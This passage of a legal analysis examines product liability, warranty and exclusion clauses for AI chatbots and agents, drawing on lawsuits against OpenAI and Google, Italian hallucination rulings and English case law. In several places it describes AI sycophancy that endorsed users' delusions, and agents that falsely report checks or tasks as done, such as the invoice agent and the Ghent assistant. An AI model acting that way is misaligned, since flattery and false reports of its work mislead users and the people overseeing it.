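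The episode does not prove the plaintiffs' case, because the bad version was in use for only a few days. Adam Raine, the Californian teenager whose parents brought one of the best-known suits, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update. Shamblin died in July, well after OpenAI withdrew it. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that the ordinary GPT-4o was too sycophantic. But OpenAI's account helps them show that sycophancy is a tendency of the model rather than an accident of one conversation, and that the developer could reduce it.

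### Two tests for a defective design

American courts mainly use two tests to decide whether a product's design is defective. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The court considers how likely and how serious the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and how much that design would have raised costs or made the product less useful.

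States combine these tests differently. In *Barker v Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court allowed claimants to use either. Under the risk-benefit test, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. California later restricted the expectations test to products that people understand well enough from everyday experience to know how safe they should be. Florida's highest court returned to the expectations test in *Aubin v Union Carbide* (2015) and does not require claimants to prove an alternative design.

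It is unclear what an ordinary consumer expects of a chatbot. OpenAI could argue that everyone knows chatbots are friendly and sometimes wrong. The plaintiffs would reply that nobody expects a product sold as a helpful assistant to encourage a delusion. The consumer expectations test suits the plaintiffs if jurors can use common experience to judge what consumers expect. But a California judge might decide that the safety of a language model is too technical for that test and have the jury apply the risk-utility test instead.

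An alternative design may be hard to identify in a language model. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no particular piece of programming produces a given answer. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But a claimant can compare two versions of the product without having to find the faulty line of code. The earlier version of GPT-4o was a feasible alternative to the April update, since OpenAI went back to it.

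Suppose experts run 1,000 scripted conversations in which a user describes a delusion. The version the company sold endorses the delusion in 120 conversations, and a retrained version does in 15. In another 1,000 conversations, the user says something strange but true, for example that a former partner is following her. The sold version wrongly doubts her in 10 conversations and the retrained version in 30. The claimant would argue that preventing 105 endorsements justifies 20 extra mistakes. The company would argue that disbelieving a woman who is being stalked can be dangerous too. A jury would have to weigh the two kinds of harm and would need to know how often each situation arises in real use.

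Some alternative designs don't require changing the model. A company could check ages, turn off memory for children, or direct a user who mentions suicide to a person who can help. These measures are easier to prove feasible, and they more clearly count as design under Conway's distinction.

### How merchantability compares

Under the American warranty of merchantability, goods must be fit for their ordinary purposes. This standard is close to the consumer expectations test, which grew partly out of warranty law, and it does not require the buyer to prove that a better design existed. It also covers products that are safe but of poor quality, whereas the two tort tests concern safety and require an injury.

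*Denny v Ford* (1995) shows that the difference between the risk-utility test and the warranty of merchantability can decide a case. Nancy Denny's Ford Bronco II rolled over when she braked to avoid a deer. Ford argued that the features that made the vehicle less stable, such as its high ground clearance, were needed for off-road driving. The jury found that the vehicle was not defective under the risk-utility test but that Ford had breached the warranty. New York's highest court held that a jury could reach both conclusions without contradiction. The off-road benefits might justify the design, but Ford had also marketed the vehicle for ordinary roads, where it was not safe enough.

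By analogy, a chatbot's warmth may do more good than harm overall, because it comforts many lonely people and misleads a few. The company could therefore win on risk and utility but still lose on merchantability if it sold the chatbot as a source of reliable advice. A chatbot that habitually agrees with its users gives unreliable advice, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Tort law would do little for a user whose only loss is financial, because American courts generally leave such losses to contract. For example, a woman who pays $20 a month for a chatbot might ask for its honest opinion of her plan for a café, receive a score of 8 out of 10, invest $40,000 and lose it. If an expert later found that the chatbot gives the same plan an average of 8 when users present it as their own and 5 when they present it as a competitor's, the difference would be strong evidence that the chatbot was unfit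 for giving opinions. Recovering the $40,000 would be much harder, because the supplier would say that cafés often fail and that no sensible person invests her savings on a chatbot's score.

### Why the complaints leave out the implied warranty

Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) is typical of the suits against OpenAI. It claims strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, along with unfair competition and related claims, but not breach of an implied warranty. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), which summarises a suit filed on 4 November over a 13-year-old girl's use of Gemini, lists no implied warranty claim either. The published summaries of the claims in *Garcia*, *Raine* and the two Soelberg cases also list none. Judges in these cases have therefore had no warranty claim to rule on.

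The lawyers have good reasons to bring tort claims. Many people use ChatGPT without paying, so it is hard to say that they bought anything, and even a subscription may not be a sale of goods. A tort claim avoids both problems. The estate of someone like Adams can also bring one, although she had bought nothing from OpenAI and the plaintiffs attribute her death to another person's conversations with ChatGPT.

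An older case would also discourage them. In *Cardozo v True* (1977), a woman in Florida was preparing a dish from a cookbook when she ate a piece of a plant that was poisonous uncooked. She sued the bookshop for breach of the implied warranty. The court held that the warranty covered the physical book but not the information in it, at least where the shop did not know of the danger. Sir Iain Glidewell took the opposite view in *St Albans*, using the example of a faulty car repair manual.

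A chatbot user could distinguish *Cardozo*. The bookshop had not written the recipe and could not check every book it sold, whereas OpenAI built the system that produces the answers. In *Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers relied on it and needed liver transplants. But the court suggested that software which "fails to yield the result for which it was designed" might be a product. A sycophantic chatbot does not fit that description easily, because it may produce exactly what its training rewarded. The user would have to argue that the company designed it to help people, and that approval was only a poor measure of help.

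OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings. If a judge agrees that it is not a product, the strict liability claims fail, but the negligence claims might still proceed. In 2023 a California judge held that social media platforms were not products for strict liability but let the users' negligence claims continue.

### Changing outputs and free speech

Google, which is defending a suit over the death of 36-year-old Jonathan Gavalas, has made the fullest argument that product liability does not suit chatbots. Gavalas's father alleges that Gemini drew his son into delusions, sent him to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami airport, and finally led him to kill himself (O'Brien, 2026). According to Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit*, Google's spokesperson described the conversations as a lengthy fantasy role-play and said that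 its models generally handle such conversations well but are "not perfect".

In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) summarises Google's argument that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not a suitable target for product liability. A car leaves the factory in a fixed state that an expert can examine, but Gemini writes a different reply in every conversation, partly in response to the user. MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026) reports that Google also argued that the father's claims, though presented as design claims, are about what Gemini said.

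Google's first point is weaker than it looks. Each reply is different, but the same model produces them all until Google changes it, and an expert can measure how often that model encourages a delusion. A raised risk was enough to make Courtney's pacemaker defective. Google's second point is more serious, because the plaintiffs will have to show the jury what Gemini wrote, and the jury may well attribute the harm to those words rather than to the model's design.

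Sycophancy is a useful test of the distinction between a model's words and its design. It looks like design because it expresses no particular idea: a sycophantic model may praise a plan to leave a job and equally praise a plan to stay. But a novelist's style also stays the same across subjects, and no American court would hold a publisher strictly liable for a flattering style.

The underlying issue is the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, including through damages awards. In *Garcia*, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the app's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. She cited a Supreme Court justice's doubts about whether a platform that lets AI choose which posts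 to remove is still making a human, expressive choice.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from the American free-speech group FIRE, criticises this as "only a cursory analysis". The criticism has some merit, because courts have protected video games and role-playing games against similar suits, and a reader's interest in receiving information does not obviously depend on who or what composed it. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that Garcia's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects expressions of human will and not the output of an "unpredictable, non-determinative system". The Gavalas family makes much the same argument. If judges accepted it along with Google's argument that a chatbot's replies are too changeable to be a product, the replies would be neither speech nor a product.

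Even if the output is speech, the law does not protect all speech. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit over false statements that he says Google's AI made about him, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation law covers harmful statements, so Starbuck does not need to show that the AI is a product. A speech defence would also be weaker against a claim about a missing age check than against a claim about a chatbot's reply. Still, Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories such as Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope". The companies have yet to put their arguments to an appeal court on a full set of facts.

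### Vulnerable users and the cause of a death

The companies can also argue that most people use chatbots without harm, and that those who were harmed were already ill. This resembles the sales law case of the tweed coat, whose buyer had a rare skin condition unknown to the seller. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The plaintiffs put the number of weekly users at more than 700 million in their petition, so the estimate implies over a million people a week. These users are a small share of the total, but OpenAI can hardly call them unforeseeable when it has estimated how many there are.

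Proving what caused a particular death is harder. Suicide usually has several causes, and even a complete record of the conversations shows only what the chatbot wrote, not what the user would have done without it. As in the Vioxx case, proving that a product tends to cause harm does not prove that it harmed a particular person. A plaintiff has a stronger case if the record shows the chatbot discouraging the user from seeking available help, because the jury can then see a specific point where a safer design might have changed the outcome.

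Conway thought Garcia had alleged enough on these issues to continue. She reasoned that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. Garcia also said she would have stopped her son from using the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway did not require her to show a history of obeying warnings.

Foreseeability is a harder question when a user attacks someone else. A plaintiff suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it had no way of knowing his plans and no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him. The strength of this defense depends on what he told the chatbot. If he described his plan, OpenAI's systems received that information even if no employee read it,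 and a court would have to decide whether that counts as knowledge.

### The state attorneys general

States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, though each state filed its own.

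They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. They also say it wrongly described ChatGPT as trustworthy and reliable. The harms they list range from encouraging suicide and delusions to giving bad tax advice. They cite the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and keep them engaged. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update partly supports this, since user approval did help make the model sycophantic. But the company described the sycophancy as unintended and withdrew the update within days, which does not look like a plan to make users dependent.

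These allegations are closer to sales law than the families' claims are because, like the sales rules on labels and public statements, they concern whether the product matches what its maker said about it. A state that sues over misleading claims generally does not have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death, but it does have to show that the statements about safety were definite enough to mislead. OpenAI will probably reply that it also told users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

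## The Italian chatbot decisions and terms that exclude liability

In spring 2025 Italy's competition authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), began investigating whether three suppliers had warned users clearly enough that their chatbots make mistakes. The suppliers were DeepSeek of China, Mistral AI of France, and Scaleup, a Turkish company whose NOVA AI app gives users access to models from several other companies.

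### Three investigations and no finding of breach

The authority suspected that the companies had not told users enough about hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a model presents as fact. This could be an unfair commercial practice. *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*, by the trade publication PPC Land (2026), reports that the authority treated the choice to use a chatbot as a commercial decision even when the user pays nothing.

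DeepSeek had shown Italian users a short notice in English, "Generated by AI, for reference only". It told the authority that no AI company had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It then offered to tell users, in a permanent Italian notice below the chat box, always to verify the answers because they may contain inaccuracies. A similar notice would appear on the sign-up page, and another inside answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms and to reduce hallucinations through better training data, further training and access to current sources. In its decision of 16 December 2025, AGCM (2025) called the new notice clearer than the old one, partly because it contained the word "always".

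Mistral argued that everyone knows AI systems can hallucinate, and pointed out that its help centre had a page on the subject. AGCM (2026) did not rule on either argument. In February it accepted Mistral's promise to display a permanent notice that its chatbot can make mistakes, with a link to fuller terms in Italian. In April it accepted similar promises from Scaleup, which also agreed to explain that NOVA AI only passes on other chatbots' answers and does not combine them.

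AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026) confirms that all three cases ended without a finding of infringement. A company that breaks its commitments risks a fine of up to €10 million. But as PPC Land points out, DeepSeek has to report only that it has taken the promised measures, not that its error rate has fallen.

The decisions concern what a company tells its users, under rules separate from contract law, so they do not establish that a chatbot that invents facts breaks a promise of quality. A supplier could still cite them in a contract case, because the authority accepted that developers cannot yet eliminate hallucinations, so a reasonable buyer may expect some. The buyer would answer that the same authority thought users needed a clearer warning, which suggests that not all of them already knew about the problem.

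A warning to check the answers also helps a supplier more with some claims than with others. A user who ignores it and loses money may struggle to blame the supplier for the loss. But a product saves users less work if they have to check everything, and the warning does not make up for that lost value. The warning is also of little use once an agent has done something like delete a file, because it is then too late to check.

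### Pointing out a defect before the sale

In Britain, the promise of satisfactory quality does not cover a defect that the seller "specifically" drew to the buyer's attention before the contract. This exception is in section 14(2C) of the Sale of Goods Act 1979 for goods and section 34(4) of the Consumer Rights Act 2015 for digital content.

*Bartlett v Sidney Marcus* (1965), decided under the older law of merchantable quality, shows that disclosing a defect can protect a seller even if the defect proves worse than described. A dealer told the buyer of a second-hand Jaguar that its clutch needed a small repair, and the buyer took £25 off the price instead of having the dealer fix it. The repair cost about £84. The Court of Appeal held that the car was merchantable because the buyer had known about the clutch and accepted the risk that it was worse than it seemed.

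The warning "This chatbot may make mistakes" is much less specific. It is like a dealer saying that cars sometimes break down, from which the buyer learns nothing about the clutch. The warning probably covers the occasional misread figure, but not the invoice agent's reports of bank checks it never made. The supplier could still rely on the warning as one of the circumstances that affect what a reasonable person would find satisfactory, but everything else it told the buyer, including its advertising, would count too.

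Developers also publish long reports on new models, often called system cards, which sometimes state how often a model misbehaved in tests. Suppose a system card states that, in 0.5% of coding tasks, the model claimed to have completed a step it had skipped. That is specific enough to identify the defect, but the seller has not drawn it to the buyer's attention if it appears only on page 140 of a document the buyer has no reason to open. The figure also comes from coding tasks, so a bookkeeping firm could fairly say it did not know what to expect when the model handled invoices.

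The seller could solve both problems with one sentence in an email before the sale: "On 4,000 invoices a month, expect the agent to report about 20 checks that it did not make." *Bartlett* suggests that a firm that read this before buying would have no claim if the true number were 30. If it were 400, the firm could argue that the seller had disclosed a different and much smaller problem.

The timing of a warning also matters. ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and "hallucinations"* (2026), a law firm's comment on the Mistral decision, concludes that a supplier should warn users during the conversation, when the risk arises. That is sensible consumer protection, but a notice that a customer first sees in the chat window may come after the contract is made. Under the British exception, the notice on DeepSeek's sign-up page would carry more weight, because users see it before they register. For a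 monthly subscriber, a notice seen in June might also count for the contract that begins in July.

The exception does not apply to fitness for a particular purpose, but disclosure can still defeat a fitness claim. A buyer who knows that an agent invents checks cannot reasonably rely on the seller's judgment that the agent is suitable for carrying out checks.

### Consent to a lower standard

European Union law requires more of a supplier that wants to sell a consumer something below the normal standard. Under Article 8(5) of the Digital Content Directive, the supplier must specifically inform the consumer that a particular characteristic departs from what the directive normally requires, and the consumer must accept that departure "expressly and separately" when making the contract. The preamble gives ticking a box or pressing a button as examples.

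The Italian notices would not meet this test. DeepSeek's new sign-up page has a statement that users accept its terms and privacy policy by registering, followed by a warning about inaccuracies. Users click "Register" once for everything, so they do not accept the inaccuracies separately. The notice also doesn't identify a particular characteristic that falls below the normal standard.

For the woman in Ghent whose assistant falsely claimed to have cancelled her gym membership, a valid consent box would have to be worded something like "I accept that this assistant sometimes reports completing a task when it has not." Few companies would want to put that next to the payment button. Asking for this consent would also weaken the supplier's usual defence in court, that all assistants make such mistakes, because it suggests that the supplier's product is worse than others of its type. If all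 assistants do make such mistakes, the supplier doesn't need the consent.

### What AI suppliers' contracts exclude

Most suppliers instead rely on exclusion clauses, which apply to faults that nobody has identified. Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for businesses, Anthropic supplies the service and its outputs "as is" and expressly rejects any implied warranty of merchantability or fitness for a particular purpose. Customers must decide whether an output suits their use and whether a person should review it. Anthropic excludes liability for several kinds of loss, including lost profits, lost data and "anticipated savings", and caps its liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

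OpenAI's terms are similar. ConductAtlas, a website that records changes to online contracts, quotes business terms under which OpenAI does not promise that its services will meet a customer's requirements, that content will be accurate or that anyone will correct defects. It also quotes consumer terms, which it says apply to users in the rest of the world, that supply the services "as is" except where the law forbids it. OpenAI's *Service Terms* go further for features still in testing, giving no warranty that they will be free of errors or that content will be safe from loss.

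Anthropic's consumer terms vary by location. The general version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) caps liability at $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater. It also warns that actions the system takes for a user "may not be error free or operate as you intended", which comes closer to describing a misaligned agent than the usual warning about inaccurate answers. The United Kingdom version (2025) contains the same warning and a similar cap of £100 or six months' fees, but adds that nothing in the contract limits a paying subscriber's rights to services that are "of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described".

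That last sentence could also help British subscribers argue that a chatbot is digital content, because it lists the digital content rights in Anthropic's own contract. The classification matters because the Consumer Rights Act gives those three rights to buyers of goods and digital content, while a buyer of services gets only reasonable care. Anthropic could answer that it was only preserving whatever rights the law gives, but a court would usually resolve a real doubt about the wording in the consumer's favour.

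### When an English court enforces the clause

The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 is the main control in England on terms that exclude liability in contracts between businesses. A supplier that uses its own standard terms can exclude or limit its liability for breach only if the term is reasonable. The Act applies the same test to a clause that excludes the promises of quality and fitness in a sale of goods. The supplier must prove that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. Judges consider the parties' bargaining strength, the choices the customer had, and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss.

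ICL's contract with St Albans limited its liability to the lesser of the item's price and £100,000, although the council's net loss was far larger. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales first had to decide whether the Act applied. ICL argued that the council had not dealt on its standard terms because the parties had negotiated. Lord Justice Nourse called that reading impossible, because a customer deals on a supplier's standard terms by entering into a contract that contains them. The negotiations had left ICL's general conditions "effectively untouched".

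At trial, Mr Justice Scott Baker had decided that the cap was unreasonable. ICL was in the stronger position, because few companies could supply such a system and the council had a deadline set by Parliament. The £100,000 cap was small compared with the likely loss, ICL could not justify the figure, and it had £50 million of insurance. He thought it fairer for ICL to carry the risk and spread the cost among its customers than for the people of St Albans to bear it. The appeal judges upheld his conclusion because an appeal court should change a decision on reasonableness only if it is plainly wrong. Nourse also thought he would have reached the same conclusion himself.

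In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a supplier's terms that excluded indirect losses and limited its liability to the price. Watford, which sold computer products by mail order, paid Sanderson about £105,000 for a new business system and claimed about £5.5 million when it worked badly. The trial judge found the terms unreasonable, but the Court of Appeal noted that the companies had similar bargaining strength and that Watford's experienced managers had negotiated a lower price and a promise that Sanderson would do its best to commit enough resources to the project. Watford also sold its own products on similar terms, so it could hardly say that it did not understand them. The appeal judges thought that courts should be slow to release experienced businesses from terms they had considered and accepted.

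*SAM Business Systems v Hedley* (2002) is worse for AI buyers because Hedley, a small firm of stockbrokers, lacked Watford's bargaining power and still lost. It needed new software before the year 2000, when its old system would stop handling dates correctly. SAM's system was seriously defective, and Judge Bowsher firmly rejected the idea that customers should pay to fix bugs merely because bugs are inevitable. But SAM's terms offered a refund if the software failed its acceptance tests and excluded almost all other liability, and Hedley never used the refund procedure. The judge considered the exclusions reasonable only because SAM had offered the refund.

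Red Sky's clause did not protect it from the Kingsway Hall hotel's claim. Judge Toulmin read the standard terms as written for customers who would study the product's documents and decide for themselves whether it suited them. Red Sky had not given the hotel those documents before the sale, and the hotel had relied on Red Sky's advice, so the exclusions did not apply. He added that they would have been unreasonable anyway.

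So a clause is more likely to survive if the customer negotiated over it, could have got better terms elsewhere, or received something worthwhile in place of damages. A firm that clicks "I agree" on an AI supplier's standard terms has not negotiated, unlike Watford. It may find that no major supplier offers better terms, just as St Albans had few suppliers to choose from. It also knows less than the supplier about the agent's failure rate, and a clause looks less reasonable when it shifts a risk to the party that cannot measure it.

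The supplier can reasonably argue that a customer paying £1,000 a month may run millions of pounds of payments through the agent, and that no supplier could charge so little if it insured every payment. A cap of a year's fees gives the customer some compensation, and the customer can insure its own payments or limit what the agent may approve without a person. But a refund like the one in *SAM* would be of little help to the invoice agent's customer, because a fault that appears in one run in 200 may only be discovered long after the acceptance tests.

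Some suppliers would try to avoid the reasonableness test by arguing that their terms define the product rather than exclude liability. On this view, a supplier that tells customers to check every output never promised an agent whose reports they could trust. Southwark lost partly because of an acknowledgement of this kind. But the 1977 Act also covers terms that prevent a duty from arising, and terms that let a supplier perform in a way substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected. A company that advertises an agent for checking invoices would have trouble persuading a judge that it had sold only suggestions about invoices.

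### The choice of Irish law

A British company that signs Anthropic's standard business contract may be unable to use the reasonableness test, because Irish law governs the contract for customers in the United Kingdom and disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin. The 1977 Act still applies if the supplier chose foreign law wholly or mainly to avoid it. That would be difficult to prove here, because British customers contract with Anthropic Ireland.

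Irish law also restricts terms that exclude liability, but the restrictions are generally weaker for a business buying a service. Under the Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980, a clause excluding the quality terms for goods must be fair and reasonable even between businesses. But a contract to supply services to a business can expressly exclude the implied duty of skill and care without meeting that test. A hosted model is probably a service, so the customer would have little to rely on beyond what Anthropic expressly promised.

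The invoice firm may be better off buying its agent from a British company that built it on Anthropic's model and sells it under an English-law contract. The 1977 Act would then apply to the British company's clause, but that company could owe its customers more than it could recover from Anthropic. Suppose it paid Anthropic £200,000 last year and has 50 customers, each of which loses £30,000 because of the same fault in the model. If its own cap fails, it owes £1.5 million. Even if it proved that Anthropic broke the contract, it would recover at most £200,000.

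### Consumers and other countries

For British consumers, section 47 of the Consumer Rights Act makes ineffective any term that excludes or restricts the promises about paid digital content, whether or not the term is reasonable. Section 31 does the same for goods. If a court treated a chatbot as a service, section 57 would still prevent the supplier from excluding its duty of reasonable care or limiting its liability to less than the price. Under the EU directive, a trader cannot contract out of the rules to the consumer's disadvantage. People who use a free chatbot have less protection in Britain, because the digital content promises generally require payment.

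American law gives suppliers much more freedom. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller can exclude the promise of merchantability by using that word, and the exclusion must be conspicuous if it is in writing. An exclusion of fitness for a particular purpose must be both written and conspicuous. An expression such as "as is" usually removes both promises. This is why the general version of Anthropic's consumer terms puts its exclusions in capital letters "to make sure that you see it". The British version uses ordinary type, and capitals would not make a banned exclusion valid there.

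Section 2-316 of the code does not let a seller use a general disclaimer to cancel a specific factual promise if the two cannot reasonably be reconciled. If a seller promises that its agent compares bank details on every invoice, the words "as is" do not cancel that promise, although the buyer may have trouble relying on a statement made outside the written contract. A court can also refuse to enforce a limit on damages that is unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair, and some states restrict "as is" sales of goods to consumers. A business that subscribes to a hosted service must first show that the code applies, at least by analogy.

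Section 64 of the Australian Consumer Law makes a term void if it would exclude the statutory guarantees. These guarantees protect business customers as well as individuals if the price is no more than A$100,000. For products that people do not ordinarily buy for personal or household use, section 64A lets the supplier limit its liability to supplying the product again or paying for a replacement, if that is fair. According to ConductAtlas, the terms of Leonardo AI, an Australian image generator, contain such a clause. If a design studio lost a client because of the images, the clause would entitle it to a new set but not to compensation for losing the client.

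A supplier can't avoid the Australian rules by choosing another country's law. Valve's contract with its customers specified Washington State law, but the guarantees still applied, and Valve paid its penalty for telling customers that they had no right to refunds. An AI supplier that used an unqualified "as is" clause with Australian customers could therefore be unable to rely on the clause and also be liable for misleading them about their rights.

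### CoCounsel and the duty to check

Suppliers often advertise reliability but tell users in the contract to check everything. An American criminal appeal shows what can happen to a professional who does not. The lawyer Steven Howe represented John Farris, who was challenging his sentence for a drugs offence. Judges noticed that Howe's main brief had the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is the AI tool in Westlaw, a major legal research service.

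In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit found three quotations in the brief that did not appear in the cited sources. The sources were real, but the brief also misdescribed two of the court's earlier decisions. For example, it described one as overturning a longer sentence of the kind Farris faced, when the decision had upheld that sentence. Howe said a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. He said he was unfamiliar with the program but did not blame it. He admitted that he had not verified the draft and accepted full responsibility.

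The judges removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. They held that a lawyer's duty to check citations applies whatever tool the lawyer uses, including tools "sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". In support, they cited *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Magesh and colleagues found that AI legal research products from two leading publishers hallucinated in 17% to 33% of tests. The researchers ran those tests in 2024, and the products have changed since.

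Westlaw's owner was not a party, and the judges did not decide whether CoCounsel was defective. If a lawyer in Howe's position sued the supplier, the supplier would cite the order to show that the real cause of the loss was the lawyer's own professional failure. That would probably defeat a claim for the lost fee, because lawyers know that they answer to the court for every quotation, and no advertisement could reasonably persuade them otherwise.

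The order would be a weaker defence to a claim that the tool was not worth its price. Howe owed his duty to the court, not to the supplier, and would have owed the same duty if a junior lawyer had written the draft. If a supplier advertised that its tool quotes only real passages, and the tool invented three in one brief, the customer received something worse than advertised. A careful lawyer who caught all three would have lost an afternoon, and the supplier could not blame that loss on a failure to check. In England, a clause that excludes liability for a misleading statement made before the contract must also be reasonable, and no clause can protect a supplier that knew the statement was false.

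### What a business buyer can negotiate

A business with enough bargaining power can avoid many of these arguments by negotiating a better contract. Lawyers can start from published templates, such as the Society for Computers and Law's sample AI clauses, but the buyer still has to decide what the product must do and how to tell whether it has done it.

Suppliers accept some large risks in their standard terms. Anthropic promises to defend business customers against claims that their authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property, and its liability cap does not apply to that promise. Customers worried about copyright wanted this protection, and a developer knows better than they do what it trained its models on. The developer also knows more about how often an agent makes false reports, so customers can make the same argument for a promise covering false reports.

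For the invoice firm, a promise that the agent will be "accurate" or "aligned" would be too vague to enforce. A better promise would be that the agent will not report a check unless the log records that it made one. No supplier is likely to guarantee that without exception, so the contract could allow a small number of failures. Suppose the target is one false report in 1,000, or four a month. An agent that meets this target on average will still exceed four in some months, so the parties might set the monthly limit at eight. If failures are independent, an agent with the agreed rate would exceed eight in only about 2% of months, while one with a rate of 1 in 200 would exceed it in more than 99%. To count the failures, the firm needs the right to compare every report with the log.

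The firm should also ask for notice before the supplier changes the model, because a new version could make the agreed rate meaningless. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises to email customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do. That helps if OpenAI removes a feature, but customers could not rely on getting an email if the model keeps all its features and becomes slightly less honest. A stronger clause would let the firm test each new version on its own invoices before switching.

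Other clauses can prohibit specific actions by the agent, such as approving payments above £10,000 or changing a supplier's bank details. The agent's supplier should enforce these limits with ordinary software where it can, because the model may fail to follow an instruction for the same reason it makes other mistakes. The firm will also want a higher cap on liability for losses from a forbidden payment. If the supplier describes the agent as safe but refuses to raise the cap to £30,000, that suggests it is less confident in the product than it claims.

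All of this has to go into the signed contract, because Anthropic's exclusions apply except where its terms expressly provide otherwise, and negotiated changes take effect only if both sides sign them. A salesperson's email saying that the agent "always checks" may support a claim for misrepresentation, but the firm would have to overcome written terms telling it not to rely on anything.
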